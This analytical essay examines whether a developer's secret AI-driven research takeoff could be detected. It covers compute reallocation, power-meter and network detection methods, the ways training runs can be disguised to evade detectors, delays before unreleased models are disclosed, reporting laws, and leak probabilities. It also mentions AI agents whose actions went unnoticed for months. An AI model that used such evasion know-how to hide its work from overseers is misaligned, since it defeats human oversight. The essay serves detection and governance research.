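A developer can also get more research compute by moving existing chips from customers to researchers. Suppose a developer has data centers with 5 gigawatts of capacity, which is realistic for a leading developer in the next year or two, and raises the share that goes to research, including training, from 50% to 80%.

| Use | Before | After | Change |
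|---|---|---|---|
| Research and training | 2.5 GW | 4.0 GW | +60% |
| Customers | 2.5 GW | 1.0 GW | −60% |
| Total | 5.0 GW | 5.0 GW | none |

Building a new site to add the same 1.5 gigawatts would cost the developer roughly $45 billion, and outsiders could watch it from the first land clearing, often for more than a year before its chips ran. Reallocating existing chips changes nothing that a satellite could photograph. It could also be much quicker, because the developer mostly has to give the same machines different work.

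A 60% increase in research compute wouldn't produce a large lead by itself. At the median values in Davidson and Houlden's takeoff simulation, it would make progress about 1.3 times as fast. The shift matters more if it lets a developer run a large automated workforce, which may take far less than 1.5 gigawatts. Chan and colleagues' estimate implies that a tenth of OpenAI's inference compute could do the work of at least 200,000 researchers. In the example, moving a tenth of the customers' compute, or 0.25 gigawatts, would raise the research share only from 50% to 55%.

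The developer might not have to take any chips from customers. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published takeoff scenario, projects that the leading company would use only 5% to 10% of its compute to run its AI researchers. A developer that already gives half its compute to research could take that much from its research share. OpenAI has been shifting research compute to internal coding work, and outsiders learned of this from the company's own report. The 30-point shift in the example is therefore an easy case for an observer to detect.

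### How developers divide their compute

OpenAI's split between research and customers is the best documented. According to press reports, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference in 2024. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, with the cost spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years, which would put actual research spending at $2 billion. That makes about $5 billion for research and training, or roughly 70% to 75% of the total, and about $2 billion for customers.

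These figures come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. They also presumably exclude what Microsoft spent to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Including that spending would lower the research share.

By 2025 OpenAI's split between research and customers was roughly even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Its projected spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion to about $9 billion, but its spending on customers grew faster. The research share fell in one year by almost as much as it rises in the example, and outsiders know this mainly from leaked or reported financial figures.

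Most research compute doesn't go to the big training runs that produce released models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that these runs made up about 10% of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, AI-generated training data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide error bars, and the Chinese figures were available only because both companies had just listed their shares in Hong Kong. But if other companies follow the same pattern, a method that detects only the largest training runs would miss most research.

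### What a power meter can distinguish

The chips in a large training run work in sync. Each processes some data, exchanges results with the others, updates the model's weights and starts again, so the group's power draw rises and falls with every cycle. Customers' requests arrive at different times, so serving them doesn't produce the same regular pulse.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, developed a method to find this pulse in the power draw of an entire facility, even when its rhythm drifts. The method needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second. In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of training runs that an operator had declared as inference but not tried to disguise, with false alarms 1% of the time. It caught at least 87% of runs within a day when they used the most effective of the eight disguises tested. In small-scale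 training, that disguise required 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result.

This is promising because an inspector, the electricity company or the building's owner could install such a meter without having to trust the operator. But a published monthly total wouldn't help, and a competitor or foreign government would normally have nothing better. Nobody has publicly tested the method on a working frontier data center either.

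Measurements closer to the chip can reveal more. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp put a current probe on a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its power draw ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier told training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, including on models it hadn't seen. The step in which the weights change made training especially easy to recognize. The researchers also tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector hardened against such attempts caught three of the four at least 99% of the time.

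Another approach uses the readings that chips already report about themselves. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses a dataset of 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised, along with 40 inference workloads and 19 that weren't AI. The paper also cites a 2023 study in which Patel and colleagues found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference in Microsoft's cloud. This suggests the difference exists in large commercial fleets as well as in laboratories. But the operator controls these readings, so an outsider would need its cooperation to get them.

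All of these methods have a more basic limitation in a software-only takeoff, which better meters won't fix. They separate training from inference, but the observer wants to separate research from customer service. An AI system is doing inference when it designs experiments or writes code for its developer, and also when it makes thousands of attempts at a problem to produce training data. If the developer in the example used all 1.5 gigawatts to run AI researchers, even a perfect classifier would label the work as inference both before and after the shift.

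If the developer used the 1.5 gigawatts for a large training run instead, the classifier would detect it. But every developer trains its next public model this way, so the pulse would show an increase in training without showing the reason for it.

The daily pattern of power use might indicate whether chips are serving customers or doing research. Customers use less at night, while AI researchers can work around the clock, so a shift to research could flatten the load, which a utility could see in hourly figures. However, developers already have good reason to fill the quiet hours. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that Anthropic schedules its training around peak hours to reduce costs. A flat load might therefore mean only that a company uses its chips efficiently.

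### Heat and network traffic

Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so a thermal image is roughly a less precise power reading. Anyone who can fly a drone nearby, as Epoch AI sometimes does, or buy a satellite image can take such a reading. But switching the same chips from customers to research would change the heat only if the chips used more or less power than before.

The change in power draw would probably be small. Suppose the whole fleet runs at 70% of capacity and so draws 3.5 gigawatts. If the reallocated chips went up to 80%, they would add 0.15 gigawatts, or about 4% of the total, spread over several sites. Hot weather or a busy week for customers could have a similar effect. Power draw might even fall, because chips used for experiments often sit idle between runs or while researchers fix failed jobs, as Denain and Wu point out.

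Moving chips from customers to research can reduce the traffic between the data center and the outside world, because customers' requests come in and answers go out, while research traffic can stay on the developer's own network. But text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, the 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI could generate in a day come to 40 terabytes, or an average of less than 4 gigabits a second. One optical fiber can carry hundreds of times as much. Prompts, images and the data needed to deliver each message would add to OpenAI's traffic, but a 60% fall in text traffic could still go unnoticed among video, backups and transfers of training data.

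An internet provider might learn more from the number of connections to a data center than from the volume of traffic. But a drop in either could be routine scheduling that moved customers to another site. Anthropic, for example, has built software that assigns its work to different chips at different cloud companies, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. An observer would have to watch most of a developer's fleet to rule out routine scheduling.

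Traffic inside the data center is far more informative. Large training runs need constant communication between chips, in patterns that depend on how the developer has split the model. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors could classify the work using measurements from network switches as well as chips. They would need access to the building or to the operator's records.

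### Usage limits and prices

Customers are the most likely to notice a large reallocation. In the example, the compute serving them falls by 60%. Unless the developer gets much more out of the remaining chips, it has to serve fewer requests or offer smaller models. It might lower usage limits, raise prices or let answers become slower, and anyone with an account could record these changes.

But a popular product produces the same signs. In spring 2026, Anthropic capped usage during peak hours, and OpenAI said it would double its own limits, Axios reported. Anthropic's accounts suggest that it capped usage because demand was growing much faster than its spending on compute, though someone watching for a takeoff could have concluded that it was moving chips to research. From the first quarter of 2026 to the second, its revenue rose 144% and its compute costs rose only 64%, according to Strauss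 and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also signaled that he would rather lose some customers for a while than buy too much capacity.

Stable usage limits don't rule out a shift of chips to research either, because better software reduces the compute that each request needs. If efficiency improved threefold a year, after ten months a developer could serve the same demand with 1 gigawatt instead of 2.5. The threefold figure is for training, and the efficiency of running models may improve at a different rate. Demand has been growing fast enough to absorb such savings, so a developer that served only the same amount of demand would probably be turning down a lot of business, though customers wouldn't necessarily see any cut.

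Growth can have the same effect. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in 2025, to 1.9 gigawatts. If it tripled again and the research share rose from half to 80%, customers would still have 20% more compute than before, while research would have almost five times as much. Outsiders would see the new data centers, but they could easily assume they were for customers.

### Too much compute for the customers

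Another way to look for a reallocation is to estimate a developer's total compute and subtract what its customers could plausibly be using. If the remainder is much too large, the developer must be using it for something else. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, an essay about how an AI company might keep a takeoff secret, raises this possibility but says the public probably couldn't do the calculation. An outsider would have to know how heavily customers use each model and how much compute each model needs.

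Outsiders are often unsure even of a developer's total computing capacity. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic used the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. The lower end is 29% below the central estimate. For a developer with 5 gigawatts, an error of that size is about 1.5 gigawatts, as much as the entire shift in the example. The range for Google DeepMind is wider, from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. OpenAI's total is easier to estimate because the company has published its capacity in gigawatts.

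Customer use is harder to estimate than the total. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing contains its first audited public accounts, but Strauss and O'Reilly found that it doesn't give the number of tokens processed for customers, or the revenue and cost per token. It also leaves out how much of the capacity under contract has been delivered or is in use. To help investors, they want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require standard figures, much as it makes oil producers report how much they produce and what a barrel costs them. The same figures would make subtracting customer use from the total far more reliable.

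For now, the nearest public substitute is revenue per dollar of compute. A shift to research should lower it, because research compute costs money and brings in no immediate sales. Anthropic's ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). If revenue fell in proportion to the customers' compute, the shift in the example would cut a ratio of 2.08 to about 0.83. That is a large drop, but Anthropic's ratio had just risen by an even larger factor within six months.

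The ratio then fell to about 1.7. In the third quarter, Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion and, according to Epoch AI's Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. A shift to research could have caused part of the drop, but the company had also spent $5 billion on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. An outsider can't separate the two effects using the accounts. The accounts also came out on November 2, so an outsider would have learned about a change made in early July about four months later.

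Cloud companies are better able to notice a shift because they know how many chips each tenant has and can usually measure how much power those chips draw. Anthropic's filing warns that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its compute needs, Forlini reports. All three compete with Anthropic in AI, so a rival could notice a shift before any government did. But a cloud company doesn't necessarily know what a tenant's work is for, and Google runs its own data centers, so no outside cloud company could observe a shift there.

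Rented compute can also move between developers. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, rents capacity at its Colossus sites to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Either side can end the arrangement on 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026), and SpaceX could then give those chips to its own researchers without building anything. Because both companies have to tell their investors about contracts of this size, such a transfer would probably become public sooner than a reallocation inside one company.

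### Checks that need the operator's cooperation

If a developer agreed to inspections, or a law required them, inspectors could learn much more than an outsider can. In the simplest arrangement, the operator declares what its chips are doing and inspectors check this against physical measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) applies this idea to the electric current that feeds each chip.

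The chips can also provide evidence. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes remote attestation, in which a protected part of the hardware signs a record of what the chip ran. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the operator hasn't altered the record. Related techniques, known as confidential computing, could let a developer prove particular facts about its work without revealing its code or data. An older proposal, by Shavit in 2023, would have developers save copies of a model's weights during training so that inspectors could later check how the model was produced.

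Much of this research is meant for agreements that would limit large training runs and leave inference unrestricted. To detect a software-only takeoff, inspectors would also have to find out who the inference was for. They couldn't learn this from a chip's power draw, but they could from billing records and signed logs of customers' requests. In the example, such records would account for about 2.5 gigawatts of computing before the shift and 1 gigawatt after it, and the developer would have to explain the other 1.5.

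## How far unreleased models run ahead, and what governments are told

Outsiders could use billing records and signed logs to check how much computing power a developer keeps for itself, but not how good its models are. They learn about the models late, from those the company releases and from whatever it publishes about the rest.

### How long companies keep models to themselves

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Developer's disclosure | Delay before disclosure | Public access |
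|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training, about August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months | March 2023 |
| o1 | November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months | September 2024 |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | July 2025 | Days after the contest | Months later at the earliest |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks | A related model on June 9, 2026 |
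| Anthropic's "Model 2" | July 15, 2026 or before | August 14, 2026 | At least 1 month | No release planned |
| The Claude version behind the Riemann proof | Unknown | November 2026 | Unknown | None at the time of the announcement |

*How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports the two longest delays. OpenAI kept o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, secret for ten months, although it was much better than earlier models in some areas. Models also aren't always available when they are announced. As America First Policy Institute points out, OpenAI announced o3, the next model in that line, in December 2024 and released it four months later.

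In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, almost as soon as it had done so. GPT-5, which OpenAI launched in August, was a different model, so anyone who judged the company's mathematical ability by its newest product would have underestimated it. AI Frontiers expected the olympiad model to stay unreleased for months more.

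Mythos Preview has the best-documented dates. Anthropic gave staff an early version on February 24 after a 24-hour review, according to the model's system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. Outsiders heard of the model within five weeks through a leak in March, before Anthropic announced it. Anthropic then gave access only to partners that maintain important software, because the model could find and exploit serious security flaws by itself.

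Based on the launch date in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the public got a model of this class 15 weeks after Anthropic's staff did. In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two configurations, Mythos 5 for trusted partners and Fable 5 for everyone (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 has reduced capabilities in several areas, and the America First Policy Institute lists AI research among them. Anyone who judges the model by Fable 5 will therefore underestimate its ability to do AI research, which matters most for spotting a software-only takeoff.

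Anthropic may never release Model 2 to the public, but its staff use it heavily for coding, agent work and producing data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company disclosed the model in a risk report that covered its models as of July 15. The America First Policy Institute mentions reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June. If that successor was Model 2, Anthropic disclosed it about seven weeks after training ended.

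The companies announced this autumn's mathematical results themselves, as OpenAI had done with the olympiad. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model, but they can't tell from it how old the model is. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published when its staff first had the version of Claude that proved the Riemann hypothesis, so outsiders can't calculate the delay.

In the cases with known dates, the delay before disclosure fell from 7–10 months to 1–2 months. Buck and Anders think competition has pushed companies to release models sooner after training. That is plausible, but the table can only include models that somebody disclosed or leaked, so it would leave out any model that has stayed secret for longer.

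Two estimates of the overall gap are similar. The America First Policy Institute puts undisclosed models about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026, but gives no source. Buck guesses that working inside a leading AI company is worth as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and employees he asked gave similar answers. His figure is weaker support for the two-month estimate than it looks, because it covers all information useful for AI safety, and he thinks the most valuable part concerns safety training and how the companies behave.

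### What a steady public trend can hide

The usual way to track released models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. It estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so a model needs results on only some of the benchmarks to get a score. A statistician could adjust marks from different school exams for difficulty in the same way, if enough pupils had sat two of the exams. According to Epoch AI, a gap of 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

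Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Suppose the leading developer's internal models start to improve at twice that rate, but the developer releases only models good enough to stay on the old trend. For simplicity, suppose also that its internal and released models start out equally good and that it releases models continuously.

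| Months since the speed-up | Best public model | Best internal model | Gap at the ordinary pace | Time the newest release spent inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 0 points | none | none |
| 6 | +7 | +14 | 6 months | 3 months |
| 12 | +14 | +28 | 12 months | 6 months |

The public trend stays straight while the developer gains a year's lead, but the models it releases are older by the time they come out. If k is the progress multiplier, a model released t months after the speed-up has already spent t × (1 − 1/k) months inside the company. At a multiplier of 5, the model released after a year would be almost ten months old. Outsiders could notice this if developers published the date on which staff first used each model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview.

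A developer can follow this plan only if competition doesn't force it to release its better models. If several companies sped up together, competition would probably force those releases, and the public trend would steepen. A steady trend is therefore better evidence against acceleration across the industry than against acceleration at one company.

Outsiders would detect an acceleration sooner if the developer always released its models after three months. The public trend would steepen three months after the internal one, and outsiders would then need a few more releases to be sure the change was real. That judgment can be imprecise even with internal data. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one, using its own version of the index with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. The recent rate was between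 1.86 and 4.3 times as high, depending on where Anthropic split the timeline. Few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the new model well.

The index also couldn't show why progress had accelerated. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the acceleration to advances by human researchers and estimated that Mythos Preview made overall progress less than twice as fast. It also noted that the improvement up to Mythos reflects help from earlier models, and that any help from Mythos itself would appear only in its successors. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research. External reviewers saw more, but everyone else could see only that progress had sped up and had to trust Anthropic about the cause.

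A general score can also miss an improvement in research ability. On Anthropic's version of the index, Model 2 is only about 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. He suspects that this understates the model because Anthropic may not have bothered to give it many general skills. Its advantage is much larger on CoBench, a test that Anthropic built from 449 real problems in its own research. The business journalist 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, gives these scores:

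| Model | CoBench score |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Anthropic's minimum estimate for a system that could replace its technical staff | 85% |

Mythos 5 beat Mythos Preview on the general index but did worse on CoBench. An observer who knew the exact index scores of all three models would therefore have ranked them in the wrong order for research. Outsiders may not have even a general score for an unreleased model. For example, Epoch AI's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician but leave its score blank.

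### Why the gap could widen

AI Frontiers expects companies to keep more of their best models to themselves as the models get better at AI research. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behavior in AI systems, describes a scenario in which the first company to automate its researchers' work pulls further ahead and releases fewer models (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, *AI Behind Closed Doors*, 2025). Outsiders then lose their main source of information just as progress speeds up. The report warns that a company could accumulate enough economic and political power undetected to disrupt democratic institutions, either gradually or suddenly.

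They acknowledge that there is very little public information about how companies use AI internally, so this is a scenario rather than a finding. Recently, companies have generally released models quickly, and they need sales to pay for their chips. Buck and Anders expect the gap between unreleased and released models to shrink further in the near term, but to widen if one company's AI systems give it a solid lead, because that company could then delay releases with less risk of falling behind.

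Model 2 appears to fit the warning, but there are less worrying explanations. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic may have specialized Model 2 for internal tasks, or held it back because a release could do harm or speed up competitors. The company probably had more than one reason, and outsiders can't tell how much each one mattered.

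*The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay co-written by a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, treats the delay before public release partly as an opportunity. If defenders get a model before the public does, they can use the interval as an "adaptation buffer" to fix security flaws before attackers have the same tool. Anthropic used Mythos Preview in roughly this way. The essay therefore recommends that CAISI examine models earlier in their development, instead of asking companies to release them sooner. Officials would then know about a lead that the public couldn't see.

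### What companies have to report

Governments have begun to require reports on frontier models, and some of the rules reach models that never leave the company.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer's internal use of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The same office | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
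| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Placing a model on the market, which may include internal use | EU AI Office | At market launch, then after material changes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident at any stage | EU AI Office | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| US voluntary framework | A plan to release a model with notable cyber capabilities | US government | Up to 30 days before other partners get it |

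California's law comes closest to covering a hidden software lead. Large developers must send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal models. They must also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company. But *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the law doesn't define "extensively". The state doesn't get the underlying test results and has no independent way to check the summaries. A company also decides for itself when a changed model needs a new disclosure. If it assesses a model in January and fine-tunes it every day in February, the model may be far more capable by March even though no single change required a new disclosure.

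The summaries also cover catastrophic risk rather than the size of a lead. A company that judged the risk low might have little reason to mention that its research had become five times faster. The law counts a developer as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so a company that sold nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence, would probably not have to file the summaries.

SB 53 also has whistleblower provisions. A large developer must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and must update them every month on its investigation. The protections apply to people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works on training methods may fall outside that group, even though engineers would be among the first to notice a takeoff. (Whether employees would speak out is a separate question from whether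 the law protects them.)

New York's RAISE Act, which became law in December 2025, has nearly the same rules for internal use. It allows only 72 hours for incident reports and has no whistleblower provisions. But it requires large developers to register with the state and renew every two years, so regulators know which companies to question, though not which models to ask about.

### Europe's rules for internal models

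European law probably covers many internal models, but nobody has tested this. The AI Act applies when a company puts an AI system into service "for own use" in the EU. Its rules for general-purpose models apply once a company places a model on the market, and a recital extends them to a model the company builds into a system it puts into service. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in real use would be covered. They think the exemption for scientific research is too narrow to protect a company that uses AI to speed up development of its commercial models. A developer that used a model only in its American offices might still fall outside the Act.

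Stix and colleagues reached a broadly similar reading after examining more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the US and the EU. They found that "deploy" could often include internal use. But even when the law covers internal use, regulators may not get much detail. Under the Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, developers write detailed reports on a model's capabilities when they place it on the market. For a model they treat as purely internal, regulators mainly see a high-level description of the company's safety procedures. The AI Office can demand documents and run its own evaluations, as RUSI notes, but it first has to know there is something to ask for.

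### The American framework

President Trump set up the US framework with an executive order on June 2, 2026. Companies may give the government access to a model before they offer it to other trusted partners, but they can decline to take part. Classified tests of cyber capabilities determine which models qualify, so a model that was excellent at AI research but unremarkable at hacking might not.

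The America First Policy Institute notes that the order provides for companies and officials to discuss whether models still under development meet the threshold, a possible exception to the framework's focus on planned releases. It is unclear whether those discussions would include any access or testing. Anthropic was using Model 2 internally within weeks of the order and had no plan to release it.

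The government also has tougher powers. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including its foreign employees' access. Anthropic suspended access for all customers, and the government lifted the last controls on Fable 5 on June 30. But according to a reportedly leaked copy, the order named only those two models, so foreign staff could have kept using a better, undisclosed one. RUSI is right that the government can require what companies now offer voluntarily, but officials can't name a model in an order if they don't know it exists.

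### When the company has to notice first

Incident reports depend on the company's own monitoring. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, describes an April 2026 incident at Anthropic that the company missed for about three months. Anthropic began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. 吕 describes a longer lapse, in which an internal setting switched off a filter against dangerous biological information for about 50,000 outside contractors for almost a year. The setting also switched off the logs that might have revealed the problem. Short reporting deadlines help little when a company hasn't noticed the problem, and a smooth takeoff might not cause any incident to report.

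Independent reviewers can learn more if companies give them access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI voluntarily gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. But such findings can take months to reach the public. In August, Anthropic stated that AI had not yet reached its early-warning threshold of doubling the speed of its research. The statement covered the models Anthropic had on July 15. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, almost four months after that date, METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

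Anthropic's own policy contains the reporting trigger closest to the start of a software-only takeoff. The company's risk reports, due every three to six months, must cover any internal model that it deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But Anthropic decides whether a model meets that description, and it can change the policy. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic has already failed to follow the policy once.

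The America First Policy Institute proposes that disclosure depend on what a model can do, whatever its stage of development. A company would have to disclose an internal model once it matched or beat the company's previous best on the government's tests. To achieve this, the institute suggests extending the voluntary framework, requiring companies to give agencies access, or having them report regularly, perhaps every month. The reports could include benchmark scores and the computing power devoted to undisclosed models, which would help officials notice a growing automated workforce. If progress ran at ten times the ordinary pace, a developer would make ten months' worth of progress between monthly reports and 30 months' worth between California's quarterly ones.

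## Whether staff, customers and investors would notice

News of a takeoff could also get out unofficially, because researchers talk and change jobs, customers compare models, and investors ask what their money has bought. The 2025 post *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* argues that a company could still hide an intelligence explosion from all three groups. The company would have reasons to hide it, few people would need to know, the company could find the money, and outsiders might not believe an employee who spoke up. The post calls this scenario "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning".

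### Why a company might want secrecy

Companies now sell models nearly as good as their best because customers bring in money and attention. The post predicts that this will change once models can do AI research, since they may then be worth more to the company doing that research than being sold. The company might also fear that a foreign state would steal the system, that rivals would speed up their own work if they knew about it, or that its own government would slow the project down or take it over. The government itself might want secrecy if it came to see the system as a military asset.

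Some of these motives conflict. A company can't hide a takeoff from its government and also get the government's help in guarding the secret. The post also concedes that foreign intelligence agencies would probably find out anyway, which weakens the case for a covert project.

Companies' conduct so far is mostly evidence against secrecy, as a commenter on the post pointed out. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, and the company called for an industrywide pause in AI development, Fortune (2026) reports. Anthropic is just as open about its goal in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems build their successors. Anthropic tells investors that it will lose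 to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

A company that wanted to hide the attempt would be unlikely to write that. But Anthropic is much less open about its results, as its redactions to METR's assessment show. Outsiders can know that a company is trying to start a takeoff without knowing how far it has got.

### How many people would have to know

The post compares an AI workforce to researchers on a secret North Korean weapons project, who can't leave the site, face regular interrogation and work under constant surveillance. Most employers couldn't run a laboratory this way, because people would refuse or do worse work. Similar control would be easier with AI systems, because they don't go home and the company can store everything they read and write and erase their memories. The author therefore thinks that a very small team could direct thousands of AI researchers while most other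 employees knew little about the work.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the team matters. Suppose that each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance every month of telling an outsider, independently of the others. (The figure is only an illustration, since nobody has measured it.)

| People who know | Chance of a leak within 4 months | Chance of a leak within 2 years |
|---|---|---|
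| 500 | 86% | More than 99% |
| 30 | 11% | 51% |

A software-only takeoff could allow a small team and a short project, which both make a leak less likely. But each person's monthly chance of leaking probably wouldn't stay at one in a thousand, since the post acknowledges that people have more reason to talk when the secret is bigger. At one in a hundred, even a team of 30 would have a 70% chance of a leak within four months.

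Getting down to 30 people would also be difficult. One reviewer of the post doubted that companies would override their employees' preferences or reorganise that quickly. The author found these objections reasonable but gave them little weight. I'd give them more, because the takeoff would start inside a company where thousands of people already use the internal models every day. Anthropic's staff, for instance, rely heavily on its unreleased Model 2. The company would have to deny them access to a much better successor to stop them from noticing it, which would slow their work and might make them suspicious.

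A company also can't assume that its AI systems will keep a secret. Anthropic took about three months to notice an April 2026 incident with its AI agents. A developer that misses its agents' actions for that long can't be sure that none of them has sent something outside the company.

### What has leaked, and what hasn't

AI companies have been bad at keeping some kinds of secrets. A leak in March revealed Anthropic's Mythos before the company announced it, and more than two dozen sources told a journalist about powerful unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI.

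Financial information has also leaked. Before Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on June 1, Fortune (2026) had learned from people familiar with the matter what annual sales rate the company was promising investors. On September 29, four weeks before the prospectus became public, PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reported figures from it, including quarterly revenue of $11.5 billion, which matches the public version. OpenAI announced its own draft filing, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*).

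A revenue figure is unusually easy to leak. Investors, lawyers and bankers all see it (Anthropic's offering had 22 underwriters), and anyone can repeat it in one sentence. The pace of research is harder to pass on. OpenAI didn't disclose o1 for about ten months, and the March leak revealed that Mythos was strong but not how quickly Anthropic would improve on it.

Even a problem that affects many people may go unnoticed or be slow to become public. Anthropic's lapse with its biological filter, for example, affected about 50,000 contractors for almost a year, though it was an accident rather than a secret.

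Resignations are an even less reliable sign, because people leave for many reasons. Money has just become a bigger reason at Anthropic, where staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). If many researchers left this winter, outsiders would struggle to tell whether they left because they were alarmed or because they could now afford to. Employees' remaining shares might discourage them from saying anything that could hurt the company, though news of a takeoff might just as well raise the share price.

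### What customers could detect

A takeoff could be harder to hide if the developer needed customers' data. The post mentions the objection that powerful models may have to learn from interactions with customers, so the company would have to keep serving them up-to-date models. This seems a weak constraint for AI research, because the developer's own researchers already do the work it wants to automate. It may matter more for medicine or law, where the most useful feedback comes from people outside the company.

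Developers depend on customers for revenue, and a company whose public models fall behind may lose business within months. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that about 250 customers each brought Anthropic more than $10 million in the year to the end of September. Customers that large can afford to compare models and switch. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models were less good in practice. Users disliked several of them, while OpenAI's Astra impressed them.

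That pressures a company to match its rivals' public models, but not to release anything better. Its customers would see a good product and have no reason to suspect that the company had a much stronger one.

An observer also can't tell from weak sales alone whether a company has fallen behind or is withholding its best models. Anthropic had Model 2 by mid-July, so for most of the quarter in which its growth slowed, it had a better model that it didn't plan to sell. I don't think this explains the slowdown.

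Competition may limit how much a company gains by holding back. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's lead could be fleeting and that the market was unlikely to be winner-take-all. A commenter on the post argues that cheap models can do much of what expensive ones do, so a jump in intelligence might be worth less than the post assumes. Any sudden jump would probably happen at one of the largest companies. The commenter adds that if only one or two companies could manage it, governments would know which to police.

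The author replies that progress could be smooth inside a company and still look sudden from outside if the company released models at the usual intervals while its internal research accelerated. The commenter is probably right about where a takeoff would start, but a government could know which companies to watch without knowing when one of them has begun to pull ahead.

### Who would pay for it

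The post gives a plausible cost range of $70 million to $2 trillion, with $10 billion to $100 billion as its main case. In 2025, it was a serious question whether private investors would put up that much for a project they couldn't see. For comparison, the post cites the Channel Tunnel ($21 billion in today's money), the Gorgon gas project ($54 billion) and Saudi Aramco's share sale, which raised $30 billion.

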